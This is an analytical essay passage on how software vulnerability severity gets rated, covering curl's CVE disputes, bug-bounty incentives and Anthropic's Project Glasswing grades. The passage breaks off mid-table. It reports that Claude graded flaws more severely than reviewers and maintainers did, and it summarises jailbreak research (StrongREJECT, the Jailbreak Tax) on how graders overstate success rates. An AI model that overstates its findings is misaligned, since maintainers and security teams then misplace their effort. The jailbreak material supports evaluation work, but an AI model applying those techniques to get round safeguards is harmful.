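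*An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, by Croft, Babar and Li (2021), compared the severity given to flaws in the Firefox browser in the original bug report with the grades that Mozilla's security team and NVD gave later. The person who filed the bug report usually chose the original severity. The data covered 2,455 bug reports over ten years. Mozilla published its grade a median of 65 days after the bug report, and NVD followed about 13 days later.

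Croft and colleagues found that the first reports often omitted severity or understated it. For example, when each source's grades are put in order, the security team ranked five of ten flaws fixed in Firefox 77 as more severe than the original reporter had, two as less severe and three the same. Mozilla put two of the ten in its top group, but NVD put the same two in its bottom group.

Mozilla's bug reports are a counterexample to the idea that first reports always exaggerate severity, but they don't show that security researchers are modest about their findings. The reports use a scale meant for all kinds of defects that measures how badly the software malfunctions. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the browser might hardly inconvenience ordinary users, so a reporter could rate it as minor on that scale without misjudging the danger.

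### The curl dispute

Some disagreements are much larger than the average gaps. One of the best-documented disputes involves curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the dispute in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023).

In July 2019, someone reported a bug in a curl option that sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. The program multiplies the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a result too large to store wraps round to a small number. A user who asked for a delay of more than 500 million years would get a retry after 384 milliseconds. (Stenberg wrote 384 seconds, but a reader corrected the unit.) The curl team decided the bug had no security consequences and fixed it that September.

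Four years later, in August 2023, Stenberg learned that somebody had obtained a CVE for the bug without telling the project. NVD had scored it 9.8, with the same eight answers as the worked example above. That score fits a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control, but this bug required a user to type an absurd number into their own command.

Stenberg objected, and *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) quotes NVD's reply. NVD explained that information about the flaw had been "particularly sparse" and that it assumes the worst in such cases to avoid underreporting severity. After looking at more sources, including discussions on Reddit, it proposed changing five answers:

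| Property | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Local |
| Privileges required | None | Low |
| Confidentiality | High | None |
| Integrity | High | None |
| Availability | High | Low |

The new score was 3.3. Correcting only the first two answers would have left it at 7.8, and correcting only the last three would have given 5.3.

NVD's explanation is only partly convincing, because its own page for the flaw already linked to the code change that fixed it. An analyst with time to read that change could have found the missing information. Scores set under a worst-case policy may therefore depend as much on the time the rater has as on what is publicly known.

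Stenberg still didn't accept 3.3, because he thought there was no vulnerability to score. But MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, refused to withdraw the record, arguing that the overflow was a real weakness that could cause far more network traffic than the user had asked for. NVD doesn't give scores of zero, because it holds that a flaw with no impact shouldn't have a CVE. So once MITRE had kept the record, the lowest score the formula could produce was 1.6.

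Other maintainers have similar complaints. *Study finds CVE security scores flawed, with third unsubstantiated* (Williams, 2025) describes a review by Aram Hovsepyan, which cites research finding that maintainers hadn't confirmed, or had contested, about 33% of the CVEs examined. Hovsepyan blames both researchers who gain prestige from CVEs and the fallback authorities that cover products without their own CNA and are reluctant to reject a report that might be genuine. But a maintainer's objection doesn't prove that a CVE is false, because maintainers have their own reasons to deny a flaw.

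In *Everything People Don't Get About CVEs*, Jeremy Mill accepted that Stenberg had valid complaints but thought that Stenberg and other developers misunderstood how security staff rate and use CVEs.

### Why curl stopped using CVSS

A second dispute followed at the end of 2024. The curl team had graded a new flaw Low and published no CVSS score. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds scores to records that lack them, and it gave this one 9.1, or Critical. Stenberg recounts in *CVSS is dead to us* that he got 5.3 from the CVSS calculator and asked CISA to reduce the score to that or lower. CISA changed it to 3.4 within ninety minutes.

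By this time, the curl project had abandoned CVSS. Stenberg's main objection is that the base formula doesn't account for how many users a flaw affects. curl runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, and is built in many different ways. A flaw that affects only a rare combination of device and build gets the same base score as one that affects everybody. The curl team instead rates each flaw on a four-level scale, from Low to Critical, based on its knowledge of the code and how people use it.

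Several readers disagreed with his diagnosis. One blamed CISA for misapplying CVSS. Another pointed out that a base score is a starting point, which each organisation should adjust to its own circumstances. A third asked how curl's developers could know how other people used their program. A member of the group that maintains CVSS agreed that one score can't suit every platform and said they were working on guidance for libraries like curl.

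The more general problem is that a false alarm mostly burdens people other than the scorer. When CISA overscores a curl flaw, automated scanners warn companies all over the world, and worried users write to the curl project. Stenberg points out that CISA doesn't have to answer them. In the earlier threshold model, the scorer faces a small F even though the total harm from a false alarm is large, so it will raise more alarms than is best for everyone else.

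Maintainers have the opposite bias, because they have to do the work when someone confirms a flaw. After the 2023 dispute, curl became a CNA, which gave it control over its own CVEs. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project is gradually raising the standard for a Low rating and treating more of the far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, both because the maintainers are overloaded and because a CVE for a problem that will never hurt anyone makes security teams everywhere do pointless work. The second reason is a good one, but overload would tempt any maintainer to dismiss real flaws too.

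Outsiders have some protection against this. In February 2026, a researcher appealed to MITRE after curl refused a CVE for a bug in how it checks a website's certificate. The attack required an address beginning with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed in June that no CVE was necessary. MITRE left the existing decision in place in both disputes, keeping a CVE in 2023 and declining to assign one in 2026. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but whoever makes the first decision may have a considerable advantage.

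The two reduced scores are good evidence that official raters can make serious errors when they grade unfamiliar software quickly. They are weak evidence of how common such errors are, because Stenberg had good reason to challenge scores that were too high, while few people would complain publicly that a government agency had scored their software too low.

### Paying by severity

Bug bounties create the most direct incentive to exaggerate, since they pay more for higher severity. Hunters propose a severity, but someone else usually decides it. How much hunters exaggerate should depend on how often that person makes mistakes and whether hunters face any penalty when a claim is overturned.

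Suppose that a Medium pays $500 and a High pays $2,000, and that a hunter with a Medium has a 10% chance of getting it accepted as a High. If a rejected claim simply pays the Medium rate, the hunter gains $150 on average by claiming High, and has nothing to lose. With a penalty P for overclaiming, it is worth trying only if

0.1 × $1,500 > 0.9 × P

A penalty of $167 is therefore enough to remove the temptation to exaggerate. If the grader were wrong 30% of the time, the penalty would have to be $643. Too large a penalty would also discourage honest hunters. A hunter with a genuine High-severity bug and a 70% chance of convincing the grader would stop claiming High if the penalty were above $3,500. With accurate graders, a programme can deter exaggeration using penalties small enough that honest hunters still risk them.

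A company that both grades a finding and pays for it saves money by marking it down. Audit contests for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, can avoid this conflict if the organiser fixes the total prize money in advance and divides it among the finders. A higher grade for one finder then costs the company nothing extra but leaves less for the others.

For instance, if ten hunters have equal findings and share $10,000, each gets $1,000. If one persuades the judge that their finding deserves five shares instead of one, that hunter gets about $3,570 and the others get about $710 each. The others would then have a strong reason to challenge the grade, provided they can see it before the organiser pays. But they would gain just as much by getting a correct High grade marked down.

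curl's programme began in April 2019 and set rewards according to the four severity levels. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project's security team investigates each report, accepts or rejects it, and explains any rejection. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate project, so the curl team didn't save anything by choosing a lower grade. Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, puts the result at 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for more than $100,000 in rewards, or at least $1,150 each on average.

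Rewards also seem to have attracted more reports of minor flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *More views on curl vulnerabilities*, shows that curl's first confirmed vulnerabilities were all High or Critical, and that the first Low appeared in 2006. At first, people reported only the worst problems, and developers fixed many smaller ones without treating them as security matters. Stenberg attributes the later growth in minor findings to greater awareness and, in recent years, to money. A bounty can therefore lower the average severity of published flaws even while encouraging each hunter to exaggerate severity.

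The programme began to break down slowly in the second half of 2024, and much faster in 2025. That year the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%, as AI tools made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg also complained that human reporters tried too hard to turn their findings into critical vulnerabilities. He noted that the bounty let people be a nuisance with little or no consequence for themselves, and that the reputation system on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, wasn't enough to stop them. The project banned and publicly mocked people who submitted AI-generated rubbish, but that didn't solve the problem either.

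Some people suggested charging a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected this because international payments would be a burden to handle and the fee could deter people with real findings. A fee would also apply equally to honest and dishonest reporters, unlike a penalty for overclaiming.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

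| Period | Rewards | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Lowest | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

The last two rows do not prove that money caused the bad reports. The number of reports fell sharply at first, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and it moved back in March. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, then found that reports were arriving faster than ever, almost all of them written with AI and most of them very good. Asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

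According to figures from HackerOne, other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, saw their reports stay level or decline slightly while curl's soared. This is another reason to doubt that money alone caused the flood of reports to curl. Stenberg still suspected that the rewards were a large part of the problem, but he didn't know why curl suffered more than other projects.

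The period without rewards is in some ways more informative about severity. Reports arrived at twice the rate and three times the share proved real, so curl was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025 without paying anyone. Yet reporters still overstated their findings. Stenberg writes that earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports described a real bug that wasn't a security problem. Combined with the confirmed share, this means nearly three in four reports of real defects overstated the defect's importance, at least in the judgement of curl's overworked team.

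Researchers rarely seem to understate severity. When curl decided in October 2026 to have people report Low and Medium flaws in public, some worried that researchers would accidentally disclose a High-severity flaw. Stenberg thought the risk was small because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. He added that the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions in recent years below High. Many of those reporters may have claimed only Low or Medium themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often the team downgraded reports.

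These overstatements fit the prediction about individual reporters better than Zhang's comparison of CNAs does. They also show that reporters can overstate findings without a cash reward. Some may want to be credited with a CVE, but Stenberg also finds that both human reporters and AI tools are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

### High scores and actual attacks

Another way to test severity scores is to see which flaws attackers use. Stenberg calls most security problems in curl theoretical because nobody has ever spotted an attack that exploited them. Even if attackers ignore nearly all the flaws rated Critical, the ratings are not necessarily inflated.

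An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose raters grade 10,000 flaws and rate 1,000 of them Critical, and attackers exploit 30 of the Critical flaws and 45 of the rest.

| | Criticals exploited | Other flaws exploited | All flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful grading | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) | 75 of 10,000 (0.75%) |
| 4,000 lesser flaws promoted at random | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 25 of 5,000 (0.5%) | 75 of 10,000 (0.75%) |

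With careful grading, 97% of flaws rated Critical are never exploited, but a Critical flaw is still six times as likely to be exploited as a lower-rated one. A company that fixed only the Critical flaws would fix 10% of all flaws and prevent 40% of the attacks. If raters then promote 4,000 lower-rated flaws to Critical at random, a Critical flaw becomes only twice as likely to be exploited as a lower-rated one, while the overall share of exploited flaws stays the same.

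So the overall share can't reveal inflation, and a comparison between severity bands is more useful. That comparison is still limited, because careless grading in both directions would also weaken the link between scores and attacks. CVSS also isn't designed to predict attacks. Half of the formula concerns damage, and attackers may prefer a moderate flaw in a widely used program to a devastating one in a rarely used program.

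The record of attacks is also incomplete. CISA publishes a list of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited, but Asadoorian warns that the list may not include every exploited flaw. An attacker who steals data quietly may leave no trace, and attackers have had little time to exploit a flaw published last month.

A warning about a flaw can also prevent the attacks that would have shown the warning was justified. In September 2026, curl's team received a report of one of the worst flaws in the program's recent history. A malicious server could use it to run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The team rated the flaw High rather than Critical because the attack required an upload of roughly the right size, knowledge of the victim's processor type and an exact sequence of memory allocations. Most attempts would probably just crash the program. The team still brought its next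 release forward by two weeks and alerted Linux distributors and paying customers in advance. If nobody ever exploits the flaw, that may be because the attack was too difficult or because users installed the fix in time.

Researchers could test for inflated severity more directly by comparing the damage from exploited flaws with their original ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. If flaws rated as a total loss of all three repeatedly caused only brief outages, the impact ratings would be too high. This test would tend to understate inflation because it would miss flaws that nobody exploited, and attackers probably choose the more damaging ones.

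Inflated scores do harm even when no attack follows. Asadoorian cites estimates that two-thirds of security organisations have an average backlog of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities and can fix fewer than half of them. When a harmless bug in a retry timer gets a score of 9.8, it goes to the front of the backlog, ahead of flaws that attackers may be using.

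## AI-found software flaws rated by three parties

Project Glasswing allows a cleaner comparison of severity ratings than the AI-written reports sent to curl. One company's AI models graded thousands of flaws, and other people then graded many of the same ones. The curl reports came from many people using different tools, so they don't show how well any one rater grades severity.

### Project Glasswing and its ledger

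Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company wouldn't release the model generally, largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software first. About 50 partners had joined the project by May. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic merged the project with its programme for vetted security professionals.

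Anthropic also runs its models on open-source software itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the results of this work, because flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public records. Outsiders therefore cannot check Anthropic's statement in May that partners had found more than ten thousand High or Critical flaws.

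A finding in open-source software can receive three severity grades. Claude gives the first when it analyses the flaw. One of six security firms that Anthropic has hired may then try to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it is real and grade it again. The software's maintainer may add a third, usually in a published advisory. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact, from Low to Critical, but doesn't give a rule for choosing between the levels.

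The public ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It shows the grades once Anthropic has sent the report, and identifies the software once the disclosure period ends. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the ledger gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
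| The firm judged it real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received a report directly from Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went out without an outside firm's check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. That rate includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it doesn't measure how many new and useful vulnerabilities Claude found. The rate has also risen since August, when the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) imply that the firms had rejected 432 findings. By November that number had fallen to 367, although the firms had reviewed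 1,368 more findings. Anthropic must have reclassified or removed some of the rejected findings. Its notes on the November update explain why three other totals fell, but not this one.

### How often the firms lowered Claude's grades

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives the best evidence on Claude's higher grades. Claude had rated 6,202 open-source findings High or Critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these:

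- 165 (9%) weren't valid.
- 493 (28%) were valid, but the reviewers graded them below High.
- 1,094 (62%) were valid and kept a High or Critical grade.

The reviewers therefore downgraded about 31% of the 1,587 valid findings to Medium or Low. These figures don't show whether they also downgraded some findings from Critical to High.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had reported results that sound very different. Expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's grade in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%.

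The two groups of findings, or the people grading them, must have differed. The definition of agreement can't explain April's higher rate, because April's test of exact agreement was the stricter one. A Critical that falls to High fails that test but still counts as "High or Critical" in May. Chance can't explain the gap either, because if reviewers generally kept 69% of valid grades, a random sample of 198 would almost never produce 89%.

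One likely difference is the kind of bug. Carlini and colleagues described mostly errors in how programs handle memory, which they chose partly because a standard tool can confirm them and the team knew them well. The later scan covered more than 1,000 projects, including some, like Temporal, where severity depends on who has permission to do what.

Another possible difference is that findings may drop out after a firm lowers their grade. The November dashboard suggests this, because it compares Claude's grades with the firms' for 1,868 findings and again shows 88% exact agreement:

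| Claude's grade | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

In this table, the firms kept 96% of Claude's High and Critical findings at High or Critical, compared with 69% of the valid ones in May. The difference may partly reflect which findings are in the table. It covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting findings still rated High or Critical after review, so one that a firm lowers to Medium is less likely to be included. Claude may also have become better at grading, or the firms more lenient.

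This could account for the whole difference. Suppose Anthropic had listed all 1,094 of the confirmed High and Critical findings from May on the ledger, but only a tenth of the 493 that the reviewers downgraded. Then 96% of the listed findings would have kept their grade. The May figure is therefore the better guide to how often Claude's High and Critical ratings are kept on review, and the November figure describes the findings that Anthropic chose to report. The April reports may have gone through a similar filter, though Carlini and colleagues don't describe how they picked the 198.

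### What maintainers thought

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared Claude's grades with the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The comparison covered ledger findings that had both grades in early September. Claude had rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had therefore graded at least 44% of Claude's High and Critical findings below High.

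The dashboard's November list of public CVEs supports this, with 52 of its 95 records (55%) labeled High or Critical. The label seems to be the maintainer's grade if there is one and an earlier rater's if not, so the share by maintainers' grades alone may be somewhat lower.

Echo, the company behind the figures on unchecked Mythos findings, examined a smaller group of 27 flaws with CVEs. As Help Net Security reports, it compared Claude's grades with those from maintainers and independent CVSS scoring:

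| Grade | Claude | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Claude's grade was higher than the later one for 13 flaws and lower for one, which was in the command-line tool jq. Only one of the eight flaws Claude rated Critical kept that rating. But the totals imply that 11 of the 13 overstated grades were only one level too high. The grade for MinIO was two levels too high, and the grade for Temporal was three.

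VulnCheck sells tools for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, and Echo sells software supply chain security. Both can gain if customers distrust the grades that come with AI findings, so their counts need checking. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) found 27 fixed flaws on the ledger in June, all with CVEs, the same number as in Echo's group. Help Net Security's article, however, wrongly gives 281 as the number of projects scanned, when it was the number that had received reports.

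VulnCheck's figures on fixes are more misleading. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts 217 fixed findings, only 15 of them added since September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the total in the trade press. That total matches the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", but Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patched findings, up 208 from 421 in the previous comparison. Garrity is right that Anthropic's own numbers don't reconcile, but VulnCheck chose the lower one as its headline figure.

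VulnCheck also treats the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries as a reason to doubt the 94.2% rate. But duplicates count as real under Anthropic's definition, and Anthropic sometimes withdraws an entry only because it has edited the details and created a replacement, so neither number is evidence that the firms approved false findings. These problems don't affect the severity comparison, which uses different data.

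### Temporal and MinIO

Claude seems to have understood the Temporal flaw itself. It reported that the server checked the ID of the attacker's own area but not the accompanying name, then passed that name to an internal service that treats every caller as an administrator. Temporal's public description gives essentially the same cause.

The report left out the conditions for an attack described earlier: write access, a known or guessed job identifier and a particular server configuration. NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* (2026) shows how Temporal used these facts to score the flaw. Temporal judged that the attack was complex, needed special conditions and required some privileges. It also judged that the attacker could read nothing confidential and could do only limited damage to data and availability.

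Claude might have found some of these conditions by reading more of the code, but the code can't show how many operators use the risky configuration.

Temporal's Low rating is also open to dispute. Its hosted service, Temporal Cloud, was vulnerable too when the attacker and victim shared the same group of servers. Other users of a hosted service may be strangers, rather than colleagues as they usually are in a company's private installation, so a rater who had the hosted service in mind could reasonably have chosen a higher grade. No outside firm graded the flaw, and NVD gave no score of its own.

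A flaw in MinIO, a system for storing large amounts of data, let an attacker read files outside the folders that MinIO is supposed to use. Claude rated the flaw Critical, the outside firm rated it High and the maintainer rated it Medium, according to a copy of the ledger entry at Vulners, a vulnerability search service.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) explains that the attacker first needed the root credential for the whole MinIO cluster. That credential already gives the highest level of access to the stored data. The flaw also affected only installations spread over several machines, and it didn't let the attacker change anything. The resulting scores were 4.9 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4.0, both Medium.

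Overlooking the credential requirement doesn't fully explain why Claude rated the flaw Critical. If the attack had needed no credential, the CVSS 3.1 score would have been 7.5, or High. A flaw that only lets an attacker read data can't score above 8.6 in that version, even if the damage spreads to other components. Claude therefore either used a different standard, believed the attacker could do more than read files, or counted what the attacker might do next with stolen keys. FIRST's guide warns against the last of these in its example of the leaked password.

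The MinIO flaw was more serious in some deployments, though. The official container image had historically run with full administrator rights by default. On systems running it that way, the attacker could read any file on the host machine, including password files and access tokens for other services. An outside firm that gave weight to this might well rate the flaw High.

According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), the company withdrew the report on 19 August and now withholds its text, so readers can no longer check Claude's reasoning. Anthropic gives no reason for the withdrawal on the page, and the public advisory still stands.

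### Why the grades fell

Random error accounts for some of the drop in severity grades. The security company Tenable reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the same prompt produced different severity rankings. Since Anthropic sent the flaws that Claude rated highest for review, some of those grades would have fallen even if Claude had no bias, for the reasons set out earlier.

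But random error and selection don't explain the November table. The firms moved 110 findings from Critical to High and only 14 from High to Critical. If Claude and the firms applied the same standard with equal care, those numbers should be about equal. Selection can't explain the gap, because Anthropic prioritizes both grades.

Selection for review could explain the difference only if Anthropic had been about eight times as likely to send a Critical for review as a High. Claude's original set of findings would then have contained about 30 Highs for every Critical. Carlini and colleagues expected more than a thousand Criticals and thousands of Highs, a far lower ratio, so Claude does seem to use "Critical" more readily than the firms do.

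Anthropic attributes the firms' lower grades to missing context, because maintainers often have their own severity rules that Claude doesn't see when it rates a flaw. Temporal and MinIO fit this explanation, as does Garrity's suggestion that Claude was making a generic judgement without expert instructions on severity. Anthropic could easily test it by having Claude regrade the same findings with each project's rules and typical configurations. If the gap closed, the problem was mainly missing information, but if Claude still chose Critical too often, the problem would be its judgement.

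Maintainers also have a motive to understate a flaw's severity. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, the company aims to share details after 30 days for High and Critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who persuades Anthropic that a High flaw is Medium might get another two weeks. This motive can't have influenced Temporal's score, which Temporal published before it received Anthropic's report.

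Anthropic has been in the maintainer's position too. In February 2026, Tenable (2026) reported a flaw in Anthropic's tool for running Claude inside GitHub that let an attacker run commands and reach secret credentials. An automated reviewer first dismissed it as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened the report the same day but graded the flaw Low, and Tenable asked why it wasn't High. Low may have been correct, but the company that found the flaw favored a higher rating than the company that maintained the tool, as their roles would predict.

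The size of the maintainers' downgrades suggests that Claude's lack of context isn't the only cause. On the ledger, firms left 96% of Claude's High and Critical grades at High or Critical, while maintainers lowered at least 44% in Garrity's comparison. If the firms already take each project's rules into account, as Anthropic says, maintainers shouldn't grade so much lower than the firms do. They may know things that the firms don't, or want less urgent work. The firms may also lean towards their client's view. (They were willing to downgrade 493 findings by May, so they weren't simply approving whatever Claude wrote.)

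But the two comparisons cover different findings. Firms had never reviewed many of the findings that went to maintainers, and those may account for much of the gap. Researchers could settle this by looking only at findings that all three parties graded. If the firm and the maintainer usually agreed with each other but not with Claude, the main problem would be Claude's grading. If Claude and the firm usually agreed with each other but not with the maintainer, researchers could give new raters the maintainer's technical information, but not the maintainer's grade, to see whether they reached the same conclusion.

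### curl and the larger claim about Mythos

curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools when they received the results of a Mythos scan in May. Garrity summarises the outcome: of five reported vulnerabilities, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was real. The curl team rated the real one Low. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, praised the clear explanations of about twenty bugs in the wider report, with hardly any false positives. But he saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than earlier tools, and concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

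*Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a later Anthropic service, a free scanner that sends maintainers AI-written reports with proposed fixes. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports from the scanner to curl and found that the project had refused to treat 19 as vulnerabilities. This doesn't contradict the firms' 94.2% rate, because a firm can count a bug as real even if the maintainer doesn't consider it a security problem.

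curl is an unusually hard test, since earlier tools had already removed many of the easier bugs. A penetration tester's review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, calls the result real but not decisive and cites the opposite experience at Firefox and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

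Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws can be true even if many of the grades are wrong. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 High or Critical flaws, and 4,450 of Claude's High and Critical findings were still unchecked. If reviewers confirmed about one in five of those, the total would reach 2,000. Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 is less certain, because it assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be confirmed as the ones it sent for review first.

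In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger has since resolved part of this objection for open-source software, but not for the partners' findings.

Low grades can also understate the danger, because raters usually grade each flaw separately but an attacker may combine several. One flaw might reveal where a program keeps something in memory, another might let the attacker change it, and a third might let them escape the program's protective sandbox. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, found that Mythos could turn several low-severity bugs into one more serious attack, while other leading models could identify many of the same bugs but often stopped before connecting them. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser attack that linked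 four vulnerabilities.

Because attackers can combine minor flaws, a maintainer who ignores every bug rated Low may leave some that an attacker can use. That doesn't justify rating every minor bug Critical, since an attack that needs four flaws fails if the maintainer fixes any one of them, and most minor bugs probably never form part of a practical attack. A better system would rate a demonstrated combination as well as the individual flaws in it.

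How well a model exploits flaws is a separate question from how well it grades them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos or from tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

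In Anthropic's demonstration on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%), while Opus 4.6 managed two. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile critique, cites Anthropic's own finding that nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. Without those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%, which is a good reason not to treat 72.4% as a general success rate. But Epoch's estimate doesn't use the Firefox test, and much of the jump came from other benchmarks, including simulated network attacks run by UK AISI.

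Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws. It counted the High and Critical CVEs from 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Claude's tendency to grade too high probably didn't cause this rise, because published CVE grades mostly come from software makers and other CNAs. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations may have found more flaws just by searching much harder. The security start-up AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

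Epoch concluded that the practical gains in discovery probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. The May review compared Mythos's severity grades only with people's, so Mythos may well grade better than earlier models and still grade too high. To measure the advance in discovery, researchers would have to give Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then have people grade the flaws without knowing which model found each one.

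## Alarming AI test results examined again

Reports that an AI model gave out dangerous instructions or tried to blackmail someone are harder to check than reports of software flaws, where people who disagree can look at the same code. This is partly because reports about AI models tend to make several claims at once, and refuting one doesn't refute the others. Suppose a red team reports that a model helped with bomb-making in 80% of attempts, that it did so because it wants to hurt people, and that bombings will follow. If another team regrades the answers and finds usable instructions in only 20%, the report overstated the rate. If the 80% figure is correct but the model had misunderstood the requests, the report overstated the interpretation. If the model was malicious but any library has the same instructions, the report overstated the consequence.

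### Jailbreak success rates

Many papers that introduce a new jailbreak claim that it works nearly 100% of the time. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argued that jailbreak developers often exaggerate their success rates, because many graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed what looked like the beginning of bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found no usable information about explosives.

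They then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to forbidden requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). The answers came from four models, using 17 jailbreaks. Nine automated graders scored the same answers. On average, a grader that only checked for the wording of a refusal scored them 0.48 too high, and one that used GPT-4 to judge how harmful each answer was scored them 0.21 too high. OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low.

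The replacement they proposed, StrongREJECT, asks a language model three questions about each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

The "refused" score is either 0 or 1, and the other two scores range from 0 to 1. The average error was only about 0.01, though a convincing answer with no specifics can still score 0.5.

Lower scores for individual jailbreaks didn't mean the models were safe. Most of the 37 jailbreaks in a larger test scored poorly, but someone who tried all of them and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 against every model. That figure is probably a little high, because choosing the best of 37 imperfect grades favours overestimates and a real attacker would have to recognise the best answer. But the researchers had deliberately picked requests that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so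 even a perfect score is weak evidence of uplift.

Jailbreaks can also make a model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse to answer questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the original models:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

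The calculation excludes questions that the jailbroken model still refused. The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and uses the jailbreaks' published names.

| Jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
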